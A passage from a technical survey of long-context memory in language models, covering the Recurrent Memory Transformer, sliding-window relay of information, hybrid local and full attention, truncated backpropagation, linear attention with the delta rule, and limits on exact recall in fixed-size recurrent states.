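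The Recurrent Memory Transformer also stores much less than Transformer-XL, keeping *m* vectors in total rather than *m* for every layer. On WikiText-103 with segments of 50 tokens, a single memory token gave a perplexity of 28.7, slightly better than the 29.0 of a 16-layer Transformer-XL with 10 cached positions, which stores 160 vectors. Ten memory tokens gave 26.4. A Transformer-XL with 100 cached positions still did better, at 25.7, and increasing the number of memory tokens from 5 to 50 helped little. The best result came from combining the two methods with longer segments of 150 tokens. A cache of 150 positions and 10 memory tokens reached 23.99, compared with 24.12 for the cache alone.

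The Recurrent Memory Transformer had a clearer advantage when the model had to carry specific information through many segments. When copying a sequence of characters, with 360 tokens of input and output divided into as many as nine segments, it made no errors, while Transformer-XL's accuracy eventually fell to that of a model without memory. With 60 memory tokens, the Recurrent Memory Transformer's accuracy began to decline once the whole sequence exceeded 720 tokens. On quadratic equations spread over six segments, it found 99 percent of the answers and Transformer-XL found 93 percent. Transformer-XL did slightly better at five segments on a task that required returning the value paired with a given key.

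Bulatov and colleagues suggest that Transformer-XL struggles because each cached state must both help predict the next token and store whatever later segments might need. Separate memory tokens remove that conflict. They also let training correct what the model stores, because gradients can pass through them into earlier segments. In language modelling, passing gradients through more segments lowered perplexity considerably, but it took much more computer memory, and training sometimes became unstable with more memory tokens. The memory-token model's advantage in copying didn't depend on this, since the main copying comparison stopped gradients between segments for both models.

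### How many layers need the cache

Transformer-XL caches states at every layer, so its cache can be large. *Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory?* (Rae and Razavi, 2020) calculates a cache of 356 MB for the 24-layer enwik8 model, which stores 3,800 states per layer, each with 1,024 numbers. The average article in the data is only about 8 KB.

They trained versions of the model in which some layers cached 2,304 states in training and 6,000 in testing, while the others cached only 128. On enwik8, 12 long caches did as well as 24, and four spread evenly through the network came close, with 0.992 bits per character compared with 0.985. Using four instead of 24 cut peak training memory from 3.4 GB to 1.1 GB and the time per token by about half.

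The location of the long caches mattered as much as their number. Twelve in the lower half of the network did worse than one in the top layer. On WikiText-103, an 18-layer model had a perplexity of 18.3 with long caches in every layer, 18.4 with three spread evenly, and 20.1 with three in the first three layers. Rae and Razavi suggest that lower layers mainly combine nearby letters and words. A layer can search for an earlier mention of a name only after the layers below have recognized the name.

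These results also show that nominal reach is a poor guide to performance. With 24 caches of 6,000 states, the enwik8 model could in principle draw on 144,000 characters. With four long and 20 short caches, it could draw on 26,560, less than a fifth as many, yet the loss rose by less than 1 percent. Both reaches are well above the length of an average article. In the 48-layer Gemma 4 model described earlier, the same share of layers, one in six, attends to the whole window.

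Rae and Razavi measured only average loss, however, which can hide the failure of a few long-range predictions. *Whole-Piece Training for Symbolic Music Language Models via Full-Horizon Compressed Recurrence* (2026) tests separately whether a shorter memory preserves long-range dependence in music models.

### Choosing which tokens to keep

*KV-Fold* (2026) applies the same idea to pretrained language models without changing their weights or adding memory tokens. It divides a long input into chunks and carries the model's attention cache from one chunk to the next. The cache remains uncompressed, so the model can still look up earlier tokens by their content.

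Another approach is to keep a fixed number of exact tokens but learn which ones to keep, as Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) did in *State Space Attention*, instead of following the usual rule of keeping the most recent. Their largest models divide the input into chunks of 16 tokens and can read 36 chunks at a time: the current one, the one before it and 34 older ones. They therefore read at most 576 tokens at a time, however long the input is.

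When a chunk becomes too old for the recent part of the window, a small second Transformer, the scorer, compares it with the 34 stored chunks and scores all 35. The lowest-scoring chunk, which may be the new one, is dropped. The scorer also takes the recent text as input, so a stored chunk's score can change as more text arrives. The main model keeps the original keys and values of the remaining chunks and attends to them in the ordinary way, so it preserves exact recall of a chunk for as long as that chunk stays in memory.

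The scorer is hard to train because dropping a relevant chunk may not cause an error until thousands of tokens later. Çakar and Pehlevan use a method called recovery. When the model gets an answer wrong, recovery replays the example several times, each time keeping one chunk that the scorer had dropped. If keeping a chunk reduces the error enough, training raises that chunk's score. In tests that removed one part of the training procedure at a time, both runs without recovery failed to learn retrieval. The full procedure succeeded in only one of three runs.

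The main comparison used models with about 400 million parameters and inputs of about 8,000 tokens. In the retrieval test, the model had to return the value assigned to a given key in a long passage of prose that also contained misleading assignments. RULER contains 13 kinds of long-context tasks.

| Model | Tokens it can read | Retrieval (%) | RULER (%) | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
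| State Space Attention | 576 | 96.6 | 56.4 | 26.9 |
| Transformer, most recent tokens | 576 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 19.8 |
| Transformer, most recent tokens | 2,048 | 34.7 | 36.5 | 19.0 |
| Transformer, full attention | 8,192 | 99.9 | 76.9 | 18.6 |

With the same budget, the learned rule was far better at finding specific facts than a window of recent tokens, and it also beat a window more than three times as long. It was still about 20 points behind full attention on RULER. A smaller model gave a similar result on a simpler task. It copied marked text from 3,072-token inputs with 98.7 percent accuracy while reading only 128 tokens at a time, compared with 100 percent for full attention and zero for a window of recent tokens.

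State Space Attention had the highest perplexity in the table because it used most of its budget for older chunks, which left little room for recent text. When Çakar and Pehlevan replaced 12 of the 34 stored chunks with the most recent ones and limited the distances the position encoding could represent, perplexity fell to 20.6 without retraining.

After training on ordinary text, the scorer still chose poorly. The main version kept 15 chunks from the beginning of an 8,000-token input and filled the rest of its memory with recent ones, whatever they contained. This made its predictions much worse than those of a simple sliding window, partly because the early chunks were farther back than any in its training. The scorer became selective only after further training on tasks that required information from far back.

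In another test, the model had to follow a chain of steps through a block of symbols hidden in an 8,000-token input. When the block was at the start, State Space Attention got 99.2 percent of the answer tokens right and full attention got 99.9 percent. When the block was at a random position, both did no better than chance. The scorer had kept 97 percent of the block, so the model had most of the information it needed but couldn't use it.

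The fixed memory saves the most space on long inputs. At about 64,000 tokens, the cache takes 54 MiB instead of 6 GiB. But a training update takes about two to six times as long as for a standard Transformer, and up to 13 times as long with recovery during the first stage of training. The model also takes two to six times as long to process a prompt, so it saves time overall only if it then generates several hundred tokens.

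The larger experiments used one random seed each. A shorter experiment reached 90 percent accuracy on the retrieval test, but two reruns with the same settings and seed ended at about 30 percent. Differences of a few points may therefore be due to chance. Çakar and Pehlevan haven't tested tasks in which the relevant information is too large for the model's memory.

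## How far information travels through stacked short windows

Transformer-XL's reach grows with depth because each layer attends to states that already contain information from older tokens. Reach grows the same way in sliding-window attention, which doesn't cut the input into segments. At each position, every layer attends only to the last *W* tokens, counting the current one. A sequence of *T* tokens needs about *T* × *W* scores per head instead of *T*², and the attention cache stops growing at *W* tokens.

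The first version of Mistral 7B, an open language model from 2023, has a window of 4,096 tokens in all 32 layers. In *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026) measured its cache at 512 MiB for a 64,000-token input. Without the window, the cache would take about 8 GiB.

### A relay, token by token

Suppose the window is 4 tokens, the network has three layers, and the first token of a medical note is "penicillin". At token 10, the window covers tokens 7 to 10, so no layer can attend to the word directly. Information about it can still reach token 10 through the tokens in between. In layer 1, token 4 attends to tokens 1 to 4 and adds some of the word's value to its own vector. In layer 2, token 7 attends to tokens 4 to 7 and takes in part of that information from token 4. In layer 3, token 10 attends to tokens 7 to 10 and gets it from token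 7. The information would need a fourth layer to reach token 11.

Each layer extends the reach by *W* − 1 tokens, so *L* layers have a nominal reach of *L* × (*W* − 1), as DeLise and Cromelin (2026) derive in *Thinking Outside the Box*. For Mistral 7B, that is 32 × 4,095 = 131,040 tokens. Older tokens cannot affect the output.

The relay works only if tokens 4 and 7 copy the word, even though the question that makes the allergy important might not come until token 10.

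### Why a signal fades on the way

In MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, Guangxuan Xiao argues that the effective reach is on the order of the window size, *W*, no matter how many layers the network has. Xiao starts from a simplified network that gives every token in the window the same attention weight, 1/*W*.

In the example above, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 routes into token 10, all with equal weight. Only one of them starts at token 1, so "penicillin" supplies 1/64 of the final vector, or 1.6 percent. Tokens 5 and 6 have twelve routes each. With more layers, the shares approach a bell curve whose standard deviation is about 0.29 × *W* × √*L*. The blog post *what i've been reading* (2025), which gives the derivation, uses twice this figure, 0.58 × *W* × √*L*, as the effective range. For 16 layers and a window of 512, that is about 1,200 tokens, compared with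 a nominal reach of 8,176.

However, the √*L* figure is the width of the bell curve, not its distance from the current token. A causal window covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the average hop is (*W* − 1)/2 tokens back and the curve is centred *L* × (*W* − 1)/2 tokens back, or 4,088 in this case. This simplified network would draw on quite old tokens, but it would blend more than a thousand of them together. That might be enough to estimate a household's typical demand, but it would be useless for recovering one word.

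Real Transformers also have a residual connection, which adds each layer's input to its output and so copies every token's own vector forward. Xiao represents this as a weighted average:

new vector = α × old vector + (1 − α) × attention output

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LT2*, restate the derivation and put α, the share carried by the residual path, at 0.9 to 0.99 in trained models. Information from *d* tokens back needs at least *d*/*W* hops through attention, and each hop multiplies its strength by 1 − α. The influence at distance *d* is therefore at most C × (1 − α)^(*d*/*W*), where C is a constant. Let ε be the strength below which influence no longer counts. Setting C to 1 and solving for the distance gives

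D = W · |ln ε| / |ln(1 − α)|

With α = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the effective reach is 4.61/3.00, or about 1.5 windows. It is 2 windows with α = 0.9 and 1 window with α = 0.99. The formula does not include the number of layers. For Mistral 7B, α = 0.95 would mean an effective reach of about 6,300 tokens, less than a twentieth of the nominal reach.

### What the formula leaves out

The constant C matters because it grows with depth. Crossing one and a half windows takes at least two hops, which can occur in any of 496 pairs of layers in a 32-layer network. Summed over all routes for α = 0.95, still with equal attention weights, about a sixth of the influence on the final vector comes from more than 1.5 windows back, and less than 1 percent comes from more than 3 windows back. The average distance is *L* × (1 − α) × (*W* − 1)/2, which is about 0.8 windows for 32 layers and 2.5 windows for 100. So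 depth extends the reach even in Xiao's own model, but at 32 layers the reach is still about a tenth of the nominal one.

Equal attention weights are a bigger simplification. A trained head can put nearly all its weight on a single token, in which case a hop blurs the signal very little. The fixed factor 1 − α also means that a signal in the model can only get weaker, whereas in a real network the feed-forward step or a later attention layer can detect a faint component of a vector and write it out again at full strength. Once token 7 holds the word, the residual connection also helps preserve it through the remaining layers.

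A trained model could therefore relay a fact much further than the formula allows, but training rewards copying a word forward only if later predictions often need it.

### What trained models relay

Kannekanti and colleagues hid a five-digit number in filler text and asked Mistral 7B for it at the end. The model returned the number in all 72 trials where it was within 4,089 tokens of the end, and in none of the 62 where it was 4,098 or more tokens away. It failed at these distances even though its stacked windows nominally reach 131,000 tokens. When the number was just outside the window, the model usually answered with a sequence such as 1234567890.

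With the same weights and the window switched off, the model found every number in 8,000-token inputs, so the window had caused the failures. But in 16,000- and 32,000-token inputs, the model without a window failed every time, even when the number was near the end. The paper lists a context length of 8,192 tokens for this model, and these failures are consistent with distances absent from its training.

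DeLise and Cromelin found more evidence of relaying. They limited the attention cache of five language models to the latest 512 tokens, then asked for a secret code that was no longer in the cache. The remaining states had been computed while older tokens were still present, so they could contain traces of the code. The models chose among four possible codes, so chance accuracy was 25 percent. Just after the code became inaccessible, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B chose correctly in 100 percent of trials, Mistral 7B in 97 percent, Llama 3.1 8B in 82 percent, and two Qwen2.5 models in 47 and 32 percent.

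A harder test placed the code 32 to 256 tokens beyond the cache and separated it from the sentence that explained where to find it. When the gap between the code and that sentence was shorter than the cache, Muse Glimmer averaged 95 percent and Mistral 54 percent. With longer gaps, they fell to 63 and 40 percent, and the other models were close to chance. The most distant code was only about 1.5 windows back, so these results do not show that models can carry an exact item across many windows.

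The two experiments differ partly in how much information the model had to relay. Choosing one of four codes takes 2 bits, while reproducing an arbitrary five-digit number takes about 17, so a weak signal could be enough for the first task but not the second. Mistral and Muse Glimmer both use sliding windows in their published designs and may have learned to relay information as a result, but the five models differ in too many other ways to tell.

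For a cleaner comparison, Yang (2026), in *Post-Boundary Bridge*, trained small models that differ only in their attention pattern. Each had 20 layers and about 205 million parameters and was trained on 8,000-token sequences. In the retrieval test, each model again chose among four candidates, at a range of distances.

| Attention pattern | Perplexity | Retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 21.5 | 69.8 |
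| Separate 128-token blocks | 30.4 | 35.8 |
| Sliding window of 128 in every layer | 23.3 | 54.3 |
| Three sliding-window layers, then one full layer, repeated | 21.3 | 76.5 |

Overlapping the windows lets information pass from one stretch to the next, and this recovered most of the perplexity lost by using separate blocks. But retrieval remained well behind full attention until some layers could attend to everything.

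### Mixing local and full attention

The usual remedy is to give most layers a short window and let every fourth to sixth layer attend to the whole input. A full-attention layer can draw on any earlier token directly, and the local layers above it can then pass that information on. In Yang's models, this arrangement matched or beat full attention while computing a little over a quarter as many attention scores.

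Yang also tried a local pattern with fewer connections and a shorter relay range than a sliding window. On its own, it scored 46.8 percent in the retrieval test, worse than sliding windows. Combined with full layers, it scored 81.3 percent against 76.5 for sliding windows, with almost the same perplexity. Once the full layers handle long distances, a long relay through the local layers seems to add little.

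Li and Cotterell (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* that combining local and full attention lets an idealized Transformer with fixed numerical precision recognize more patterns than either alone. In this setting, full attention can check whether a sequence began with a particular token but not whether it ended with one, and local attention can do the reverse.

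Gemma 3 (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses full attention in every sixth layer and a 1,024-token window in the others. The table shows the attention schedules of four models from 2026, as described in *AnchorCredit* (2026), *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), *ZGCM-1* (2026) and *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026).

| Model | Local window (tokens) | Local layers | Full layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 512 | 35 | 7 |
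| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | 128 | 39 | 9 |
| ZGCM-1 | 128 | 27 | 5 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 2,048 | 39 | 13 |

Xiaomi's researchers measured how such a schedule affects quality by training 32-billion-parameter test models with different attention patterns. With a 128-token window and no other change, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 57.3 to 54.9. The cause may be the loss of an attention sink. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head with no useful token to attend to still has to place its weight somewhere, and in trained models it often goes to the first few tokens of the input. A sliding window soon leaves those tokens behind. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) describes the resulting drop in performance as catastrophic. One solution is to keep the first tokens in the window permanently.

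Xiaomi instead added one trained number per head to the softmax denominator, so that the weights on real tokens can add up to less than one. The mixed models then matched or beat full attention on MMLU, but their results on long inputs depended heavily on window size. In the table, GSM-Infinite tests reasoning, NoLiMa tests finding facts that share few words with the question, and MRCR tests picking out one of several similar items in a long conversation.

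| Attention pattern | MMLU | GSM-Infinite | NoLiMa | RULER, 32,000 tokens | MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 57.3 | 12.3 | 49.7 | 89.4 | 32.5 |
| Mixed, window of 128 | 58.3 | 17.3 | 51.2 | 89.4 | 34.4 |
| Mixed, window of 512 | 58.3 | 17.2 | 38.5 | 84.7 | 19.6 |

The 512-token window did worse than both the 128-token window and full attention on NoLiMa, RULER and MRCR. Xiaomi's researchers suggest that layers with 512-token windows do part of the long-range work badly, whereas with 128-token windows the full-attention layers do that work. *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* reports a similar effect, but also found that very small windows hurt performance even on short inputs. The best size is still uncertain. *Sliding Window Recurrences for Sequence Models* (2025) found that models with 2,048-token windows were about as good as full attention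 and 13 percent faster, and Muse Glimmer also uses that size.

Models with the same schedule of local and full layers can differ widely in how well they retrieve old material. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on a 128,000-token version of MRCR of 66.4 for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and 13.5 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Both have five local layers for every full one, so the gain must come from other changes, such as Gemma 4's ability to reason before it answers.

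Xiaomi reports a nearly sixfold reduction in cache and attention computation for long inputs. The full-attention layers preserve exact recall, but their cache still grows with every token.

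## Fixed-size recurrent states: what they keep and what they lose

Unlike the cache of a full-attention layer, a recurrent state stays the same size however long the history becomes, so it eventually loses some of the detail. Park and Yang (2026), in *When Less Memory Helps*, write the general form as

s(t) = F(s(t−1), x(t)),  y(t) = G(s(t), x(t))

Here x(t) is the new token, s(t) is the state, y(t) is the output, and F and G are trained functions. Once F has updated the state, the software can delete the token. A Transformer with full attention fits this form only if its entire attention cache counts as the state.

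A memory trace is a simple case, in which F might multiply the old average by 0.99 and add 0.01 times the new reading. In a recurrent network, training determines F.

### A recurrent encoder beside the window

The LSTM, or long short-term memory network, dates from 1997 and is still a common choice. For each number *c* in its state, it computes a forget gate *f* and an input gate *i*, both between 0 and 1, and a candidate value *c̃*. All three depend on the new token and the network's previous output. The update is

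c(t) = f · c(t−1) + i · c̃(t)

With *f* = 0.99 and *i* = 0.01, the stored number is a memory trace. With *f* = 1 and *i* = 0, it doesn't change, so it can hold a valve setting for thousands of steps. Since the gates depend on the token, the network can store a new value when the valve moves and keep the old one otherwise.

A recurrent encoder supplements a Transformer's window with such a network. In the demand example, an LSTM could read four years of hourly readings and end with a state of 256 numbers. A trained matrix converts the state into a vector of the Transformer's width, and the Transformer treats that vector as a 513th token with its own key and value. Each new reading requires one more LSTM step, which takes the same amount of computation after ten years as after one day. The window still gives exact access to the last 512 readings.

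*Adding Recurrence to Pretrained Transformers for Improved Efficiency and Context Size* (Yoshida, Ettinger and Gimpel, 2020) adds a simple recurrent module to GPT-2, a language model with a window of 1,024 tokens. The method splits text into shorter windows, such as ten of 100 tokens instead of one of 1,000. After each window, the module pools the hidden states from all tokens and layers into one vector and passes it through a small feed-forward network. GPT-2's second layer uses the result as an extra key and value for the next window. With a 300-token window, that layer has 301 keys but still produces 300 outputs.

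After fine-tuning, this model had lower perplexity than GPT-2 for the same computation or memory, both on Wikipedia articles and on books. Passing several vectors instead of one, or supplying the vector to every layer, brought no significant improvement. These results don't show that one vector can hold enough of the past, because perplexity is a weak measure of exact recall. Information from the first window also reaches the third only if the hidden states of the second window include it.

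### Gradients that stop too early

When a forecast error is backpropagated through four years of hourly data, the LSTM is in effect a network 35,000 layers deep, and every layer's intermediate results must stay in memory. Yoshida and colleagues reduced this memory use by storing only the few vectors that pass between windows and recomputing everything else, which takes one more forward pass. An LSTM that updates its state at every token has no such window boundaries where only a few vectors pass through.

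Tallec and Ollivier (2017), in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, describe the usual shortcut. Let g(t) be the effect of a small change in the state at step *t* on the total of all later errors, including the one at step *t*. Full training computes it backwards:

g(t) = g(t+1) · ∂s(t+1)/∂s(t) + ∂error(t)/∂s(t)

The first term contains the effect on later steps. Truncated training cuts the sequence into segments of *L* steps and drops this term at the end of each segment, but the state passes into the next segment unchanged, much as Transformer-XL's cached states do.

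Truncated training therefore has the same drawback as Transformer-XL's cache, because a later error can't correct what an earlier segment stored. A gate that has learned to hold a valve setting for 300 steps may also hold it for 1,000, so *Backpropagation Through Time For Networks With Long-Term Dependencies* (2021) is too strict in concluding that a network trained this way can learn only dependencies shorter than a segment. Tallec and Ollivier point out that the state is never reset, so it can contain information about the distant past that training can use. The problem is serious when a fact is only ever used beyond the segment.

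Truncation can also push training in the wrong direction. Tallec and Ollivier demonstrate this with a row of 23 units. At each step, a unit keeps half of its own value and adds half of its right-hand neighbour's, so signals drift to the left. Each step also adds a single parameter θ to each of the ten leftmost units and subtracts it from each of the other 13. Training should bring the leftmost unit to 1.

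In the long run, each unit contributes 2θ or −2θ to the leftmost one, which settles at −6θ, and the correct value of θ is −1/6. But the 2θ contributions arrive first, and a 10-step segment contains only those, so truncated training raises θ when it should lower it. Tallec and Ollivier compare this to choosing the dose of a drug whose delayed effects differ from its immediate ones.

Segments of 100 steps also failed, even though a signal from the far end takes only about 45 steps on average to arrive. The contributions early in each segment are still mostly positive, and they outweigh the rest. If the error stays constant, their sum changes sign at a segment length of about 110, and training with 200 steps did eventually converge. A lower learning rate doesn't help with shorter segments because the updates go in the wrong direction.

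Their remedy is to cut at random points. If the probability of a cut at some step is *c*, the method multiplies the surviving term by 1/(1 − c), which makes the gradient correct on average but noisier. It converged in all five runs on the row of units. In character-by-character prediction of English text, with segments averaging 50 characters, it improved an LSTM only from 1.43 to 1.40 bits per character. *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* (2019) adjusts the segment length instead, and shows that the error from truncation shrinks geometrically with segment length if gradients decay quickly beyond the network's memory.

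Even full training has difficulty with long gaps, because the gradient passes through every intermediate step. If each step multiplies it by 0.99, only 0.004% of it remains after 1,000 steps, and if each multiplies it by 1.01, it grows about 21,000-fold. Gates reduce the problem, but according to *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (Tiezzi, Casoni et al., 2024), LSTMs and similar networks still could not handle more than a few thousand steps. Attention avoids this long chain by connecting distant steps directly (Oncescu, Morwani et al., 2026, *The Recurrent Transformer*).

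### Linear attention and the delta rule

An LSTM must also process its training data in order, which is slow on hardware built for parallel work. Linear attention avoids this by simplifying the attention formula. Without the softmax, the output for a query q is the sum of (q·k(j)) v(j) over all past tokens *j*. Since q is the same in every term, the layer can add up the rest in advance:

S ← S + v kᵀ,  output = S q

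Each entry in the table v kᵀ is one number from the value multiplied by one number from the key. The table's size doesn't depend on how many tokens the layer has read, so S is a recurrent state. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) describes how the same simplification lets a layer compute the states for a whole training sequence in parallel.

All the pairs share one table, and they interfere unless their keys are at right angles. Suppose the key (1, 0) stores the value 1 and the key (0.6, 0.8) stores the value 5. With single numbers as values, S is a row of two numbers. Plain addition gives

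S = 1 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, 4)

Reading with the first key returns 4 instead of 1, and reading with the second returns 4 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.6 instead of 5. Each result contains more of this unwanted overlap as the layer adds more pairs.

The delta rule first checks what the state already returns for the new key and then stores only the difference:

S ← S + β (v − S k) kᵀ

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. With β = 1, the first pair gives S = (1, 0). The second key then returns 0.6, so the rule adds the missing 4.4 along that key, and S becomes (1, 0) + 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.64, 3.52). The second key now returns exactly 5, but the first returns 3.64 instead of 1.

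| Method | Answer for the first key (stored 1) | Answer for the second key (stored 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 4 | 5.6 |
| Delta rule | 3.64 | 5 |
| Softmax attention, scores multiplied by 20 | 1.001 | 4.999 |

Softmax attention keeps both pairs separate, and larger scores let it put nearly all the weight on the right one. Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Delta Memory* that linear attention could reproduce softmax attention exactly if it first expanded the keys and queries into infinitely long vectors, but S would then be infinitely large too.

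The state could have held both pairs in the example, since S = (1, 5.5) returns 1 and 5. The delta rule did not reach this solution because it corrected the second answer without accounting for the effect on the first. Writing both pairs a second time would reduce the first answer from 3.64 to 1.95. A state of two numbers generally could not hold three pairs with unrelated values.

The delta rule is particularly useful when a fact changes. If a patient's dose goes from 1 to 5 under the same key, plain addition returns 6, while the delta rule returns 5. If every token has the same key of length 1 and β is 0.01, the stored value moves 1 percent of the way towards each new value, so the stored value is a memory trace.

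DeltaNet uses this rule. Gated DeltaNet also multiplies the old state by a forget gate α between 0 and 1, which depends on the current token:

S ← α S + β (v − α S k) kᵀ

Forgetting clears space, but at α = 0.99 less than 1 percent of an item would remain after 500 steps. So to keep a fact that appears only once for a long time, a layer must learn to hold α very close to 1.

### How much a fixed state can recall

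The state's size sets a hard limit on exact recall. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved this for a model that reads a random string and then has to repeat it. After reading the string, the model has only its state to work from, so two strings that lead to the same state get the same copy. A model with |S| possible states can therefore copy at most |S| of the Dᴸ strings of length *L* that an alphabet of D tokens allows. For random strings, its error rate is at least

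1 − |S| / Dᴸ

A string of 300 random letters contains about 1,410 bits, so a model with a smaller state cannot reproduce every such string. But states are usually much larger. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 32-bit numbers can store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

Their recurrent models had trouble copying long before this limit. Transformers of about 160 million parameters learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth as many examples as a Mamba model of the same size, which was the best of the recurrent models. A smaller LSTM never learned to copy strings that long. In another test, all the models learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters perfectly. On longer strings, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost immediately, while the Transformers' accuracy fell much more gradually.

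Pretrained language models showed a similar gap when they had to find a number in a phone book. Pythia Transformers did much better than Mamba models of similar size, even though Mamba had lower perplexity on ordinary text.

Newer designs recall more when trained to do so. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained small linear-attention models to store random key-value pairs and return the value for a given key. A state of *S* numbers held about *S*/32 pairs with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and about *S*/36 with 32,768. Changing the number of parameters or heads at a fixed state size made little difference. With the smaller vocabulary, each pair took up about 32 numbers, which is a lot given that a value carries only 12 bits.

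The ratio held at a larger scale. Lindqvist and Orvieto predicted that one layer with the state size of their language models could return about 3,600 pairs. When they trained single layers on 4,096 pairs, spread over about 16,000 tokens, DeltaNet returned 3,442 and plain linear attention returned 3,018.

Another test required models to copy 4,096 random tokens. The models received the correct preceding tokens at each step, and their states were frozen once copying began. Linear attention predicted 91 percent of the tokens correctly and DeltaNet 90 percent. Kimi Delta Attention, which adds a separate forget gate for each channel of the state, reached only 49 percent with a state of the same size. Many of its gates never learned to stay close to 1, so it kept erasing stored tokens.

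Ordinary language-model training doesn't develop this capacity. In models of about 340 million parameters, Lindqvist and Orvieto compared softmax attention with four kinds of linear attention on rare pairs of adjacent tokens that had already appeared in the same text, so the second token could be predicted from the earlier occurrence. The linear models' loss on these tokens was 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than that of softmax attention (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but within 0.04 nats of it on all others. The gap was widest when the earlier occurrence was at least 512 tokens back. Such pairs made up only 1.7 percent of tokens, so the gap barely affects the average loss.

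The difference was larger for copying natural text. When a 2,048-token passage appeared twice in a row, softmax attention predicted 95.4 percent of the second copy and DeltaNet 56 percent. With 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet fell to about 50 percent, no better than its score without the first copy. Further training on copying raised its 4,096-token score to 99.8 percent with the same state size. DeltaNet still reached 62 percent at 16,384 tokens, four times the longest passage in that training. If the training length had set a fixed limit, DeltaNet could not have used the first copy at that distance.

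The copying practice damaged the model's general ability, reducing its accuracy at predicting text it had not just read from 49.4 to 22.4 percent. Lindqvist and Orvieto got better results with a milder approach. During the last fifth of pretraining, they repeated some sentences later in the same text and gave more weight to tokens that became much more predictable with a longer context, a variation on the comparison Fang and colleagues used. Accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by 18.5 points on average, but perplexity also rose by 2.0.

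The Kimi variant trained with both changes throughout extracted facts correctly 48.9 percent of the time, close to the 52.1 percent of softmax attention with standard training. However, the changes improved softmax models too. Scores on finding a hidden item also varied with the wording of the question, and some fell sharply.

### Larger states and stored snapshots

In Gated DeltaNet, every write changes every number in S, so doubling the state doubles the work. Cabannes and colleagues avoid this by replacing S with a large table of slots. Each token reads from 64 slots and writes to 64, leaving the rest unchanged. To choose slots, the layer computes two short lists of scores and scores each slot by adding one number from each list. Two lists of 480 scores cover 480 × 480 = 230,400 slots, and the layer can find the best 64 without computing every sum.

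In an 8-billion-parameter model, this increased the state from 2.2 million to about 8 billion numbers while the amount of arithmetic stayed the same. At 2 bytes per number, the state takes up about 16 GB, nearly as much as Llama 3.1 8B's cache for a full window. Because this fixed-size state is so large, it saves memory only on very long inputs. Moving so much data also slows training, and each step took 16 percent longer than with Gated DeltaNet.

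All the models in this comparison used three sliding-window layers for every layer of the type being tested. The table gives accuracy in percent on RULER, averaged over inputs of about 4,000 to 131,000 tokens.

| RULER task | Gated DeltaNet | Sparse Delta Memory | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 tasks | 34.3 | 50.3 | 61.3 |
| Find a long identifier in ordinary text | 32.6 | 74.9 | 70.1 |
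| Return several stored values | 31.2 | 68.6 | 73.0 |
| Find one number among many similar pairs | 1.0 | 4.7 | 58.0 |
| Find one identifier among many similar pairs | 0.1 | 1.2 | 29.8 |

The larger state closed more than half of the average gap to full attention. It hardly helped when the input consisted of many similar pairs, as in looking up one order in a customer's long order history. Cabannes and colleagues found two causes. The first is that similar keys select the same slots, and making the keys as distinct as possible raised exact-match accuracy about tenfold. The second is the size of the state, which still affected accuracy when the keys were held fixed.

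Increasing the state further brings smaller gains. At about 0.8 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet scored 16.0 on RULER, while Sparse Delta Memory scored 20.2 with 42 million numbers in its state and 21.5 with a state 16 times as large. Part of Sparse Delta Memory's advantage comes from starting each input with a table learned in training rather than an empty one. At 1.4 billion parameters, it scored 28.0 with an empty table and 31.4 with a learned one, compared with 20.1 for Gated DeltaNet.

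Another option is to save old versions of the state before later tokens change them. *MARCH* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this in Gated DeltaNet by storing a snapshot of S every 512 tokens. In the example with two keys, a snapshot taken after the first write would still return exactly 1 for the first key. Each snapshot has a short key that summarizes its contents. Every later token computes softmax weights over these keys, reads a weighted mixture of the snapshots and adds the result to what it reads from the current state. The softmax also includes an empty option, which can take the weight when the old states aren't useful.

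The average score on six tests of retrieving information from the input rose from 19.2 to 23.3, compared with 31.3 for a Transformer with the same number of layers. Recall depended on how often the model saved a snapshot. The table shows the average percentage of hidden items found by models trained and tested with the same snapshot interval.

| Tokens between snapshots | Snapshots in 16,000 tokens | Accuracy at 4,000 tokens | Accuracy at 16,000 tokens |
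|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 58.2 | 44.8 |
| 512 | 32 | 59.6 | 39.5 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 53.2 | 33.5 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 59.5 | 28.0 |

At 4,000 tokens, changing the interval made no consistent difference. At 16,000, where more later writes can damage an early item, halving the interval added 5 to 6 points each time. However, memory grows with the input again, though by one table per interval rather than a key and value per token. Zhang and colleagues note that fixed intervals also waste space where the state hardly changes and can miss detail where it changes quickly.

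### Storing information before the question arrives

A recurrent layer must select what to store as each token arrives, while full attention can select the relevant tokens after the question arrives. Park and Yang tested whether recurrent language models store the right information if they receive a cue first.

Park and Yang gave each model a list of short fictional biographies, followed by a question about one person, such as their date of birth. In some runs, which they called cued recall, a sentence before the list named the person the question would be about. They measured how much this cue raised accuracy on the same list.

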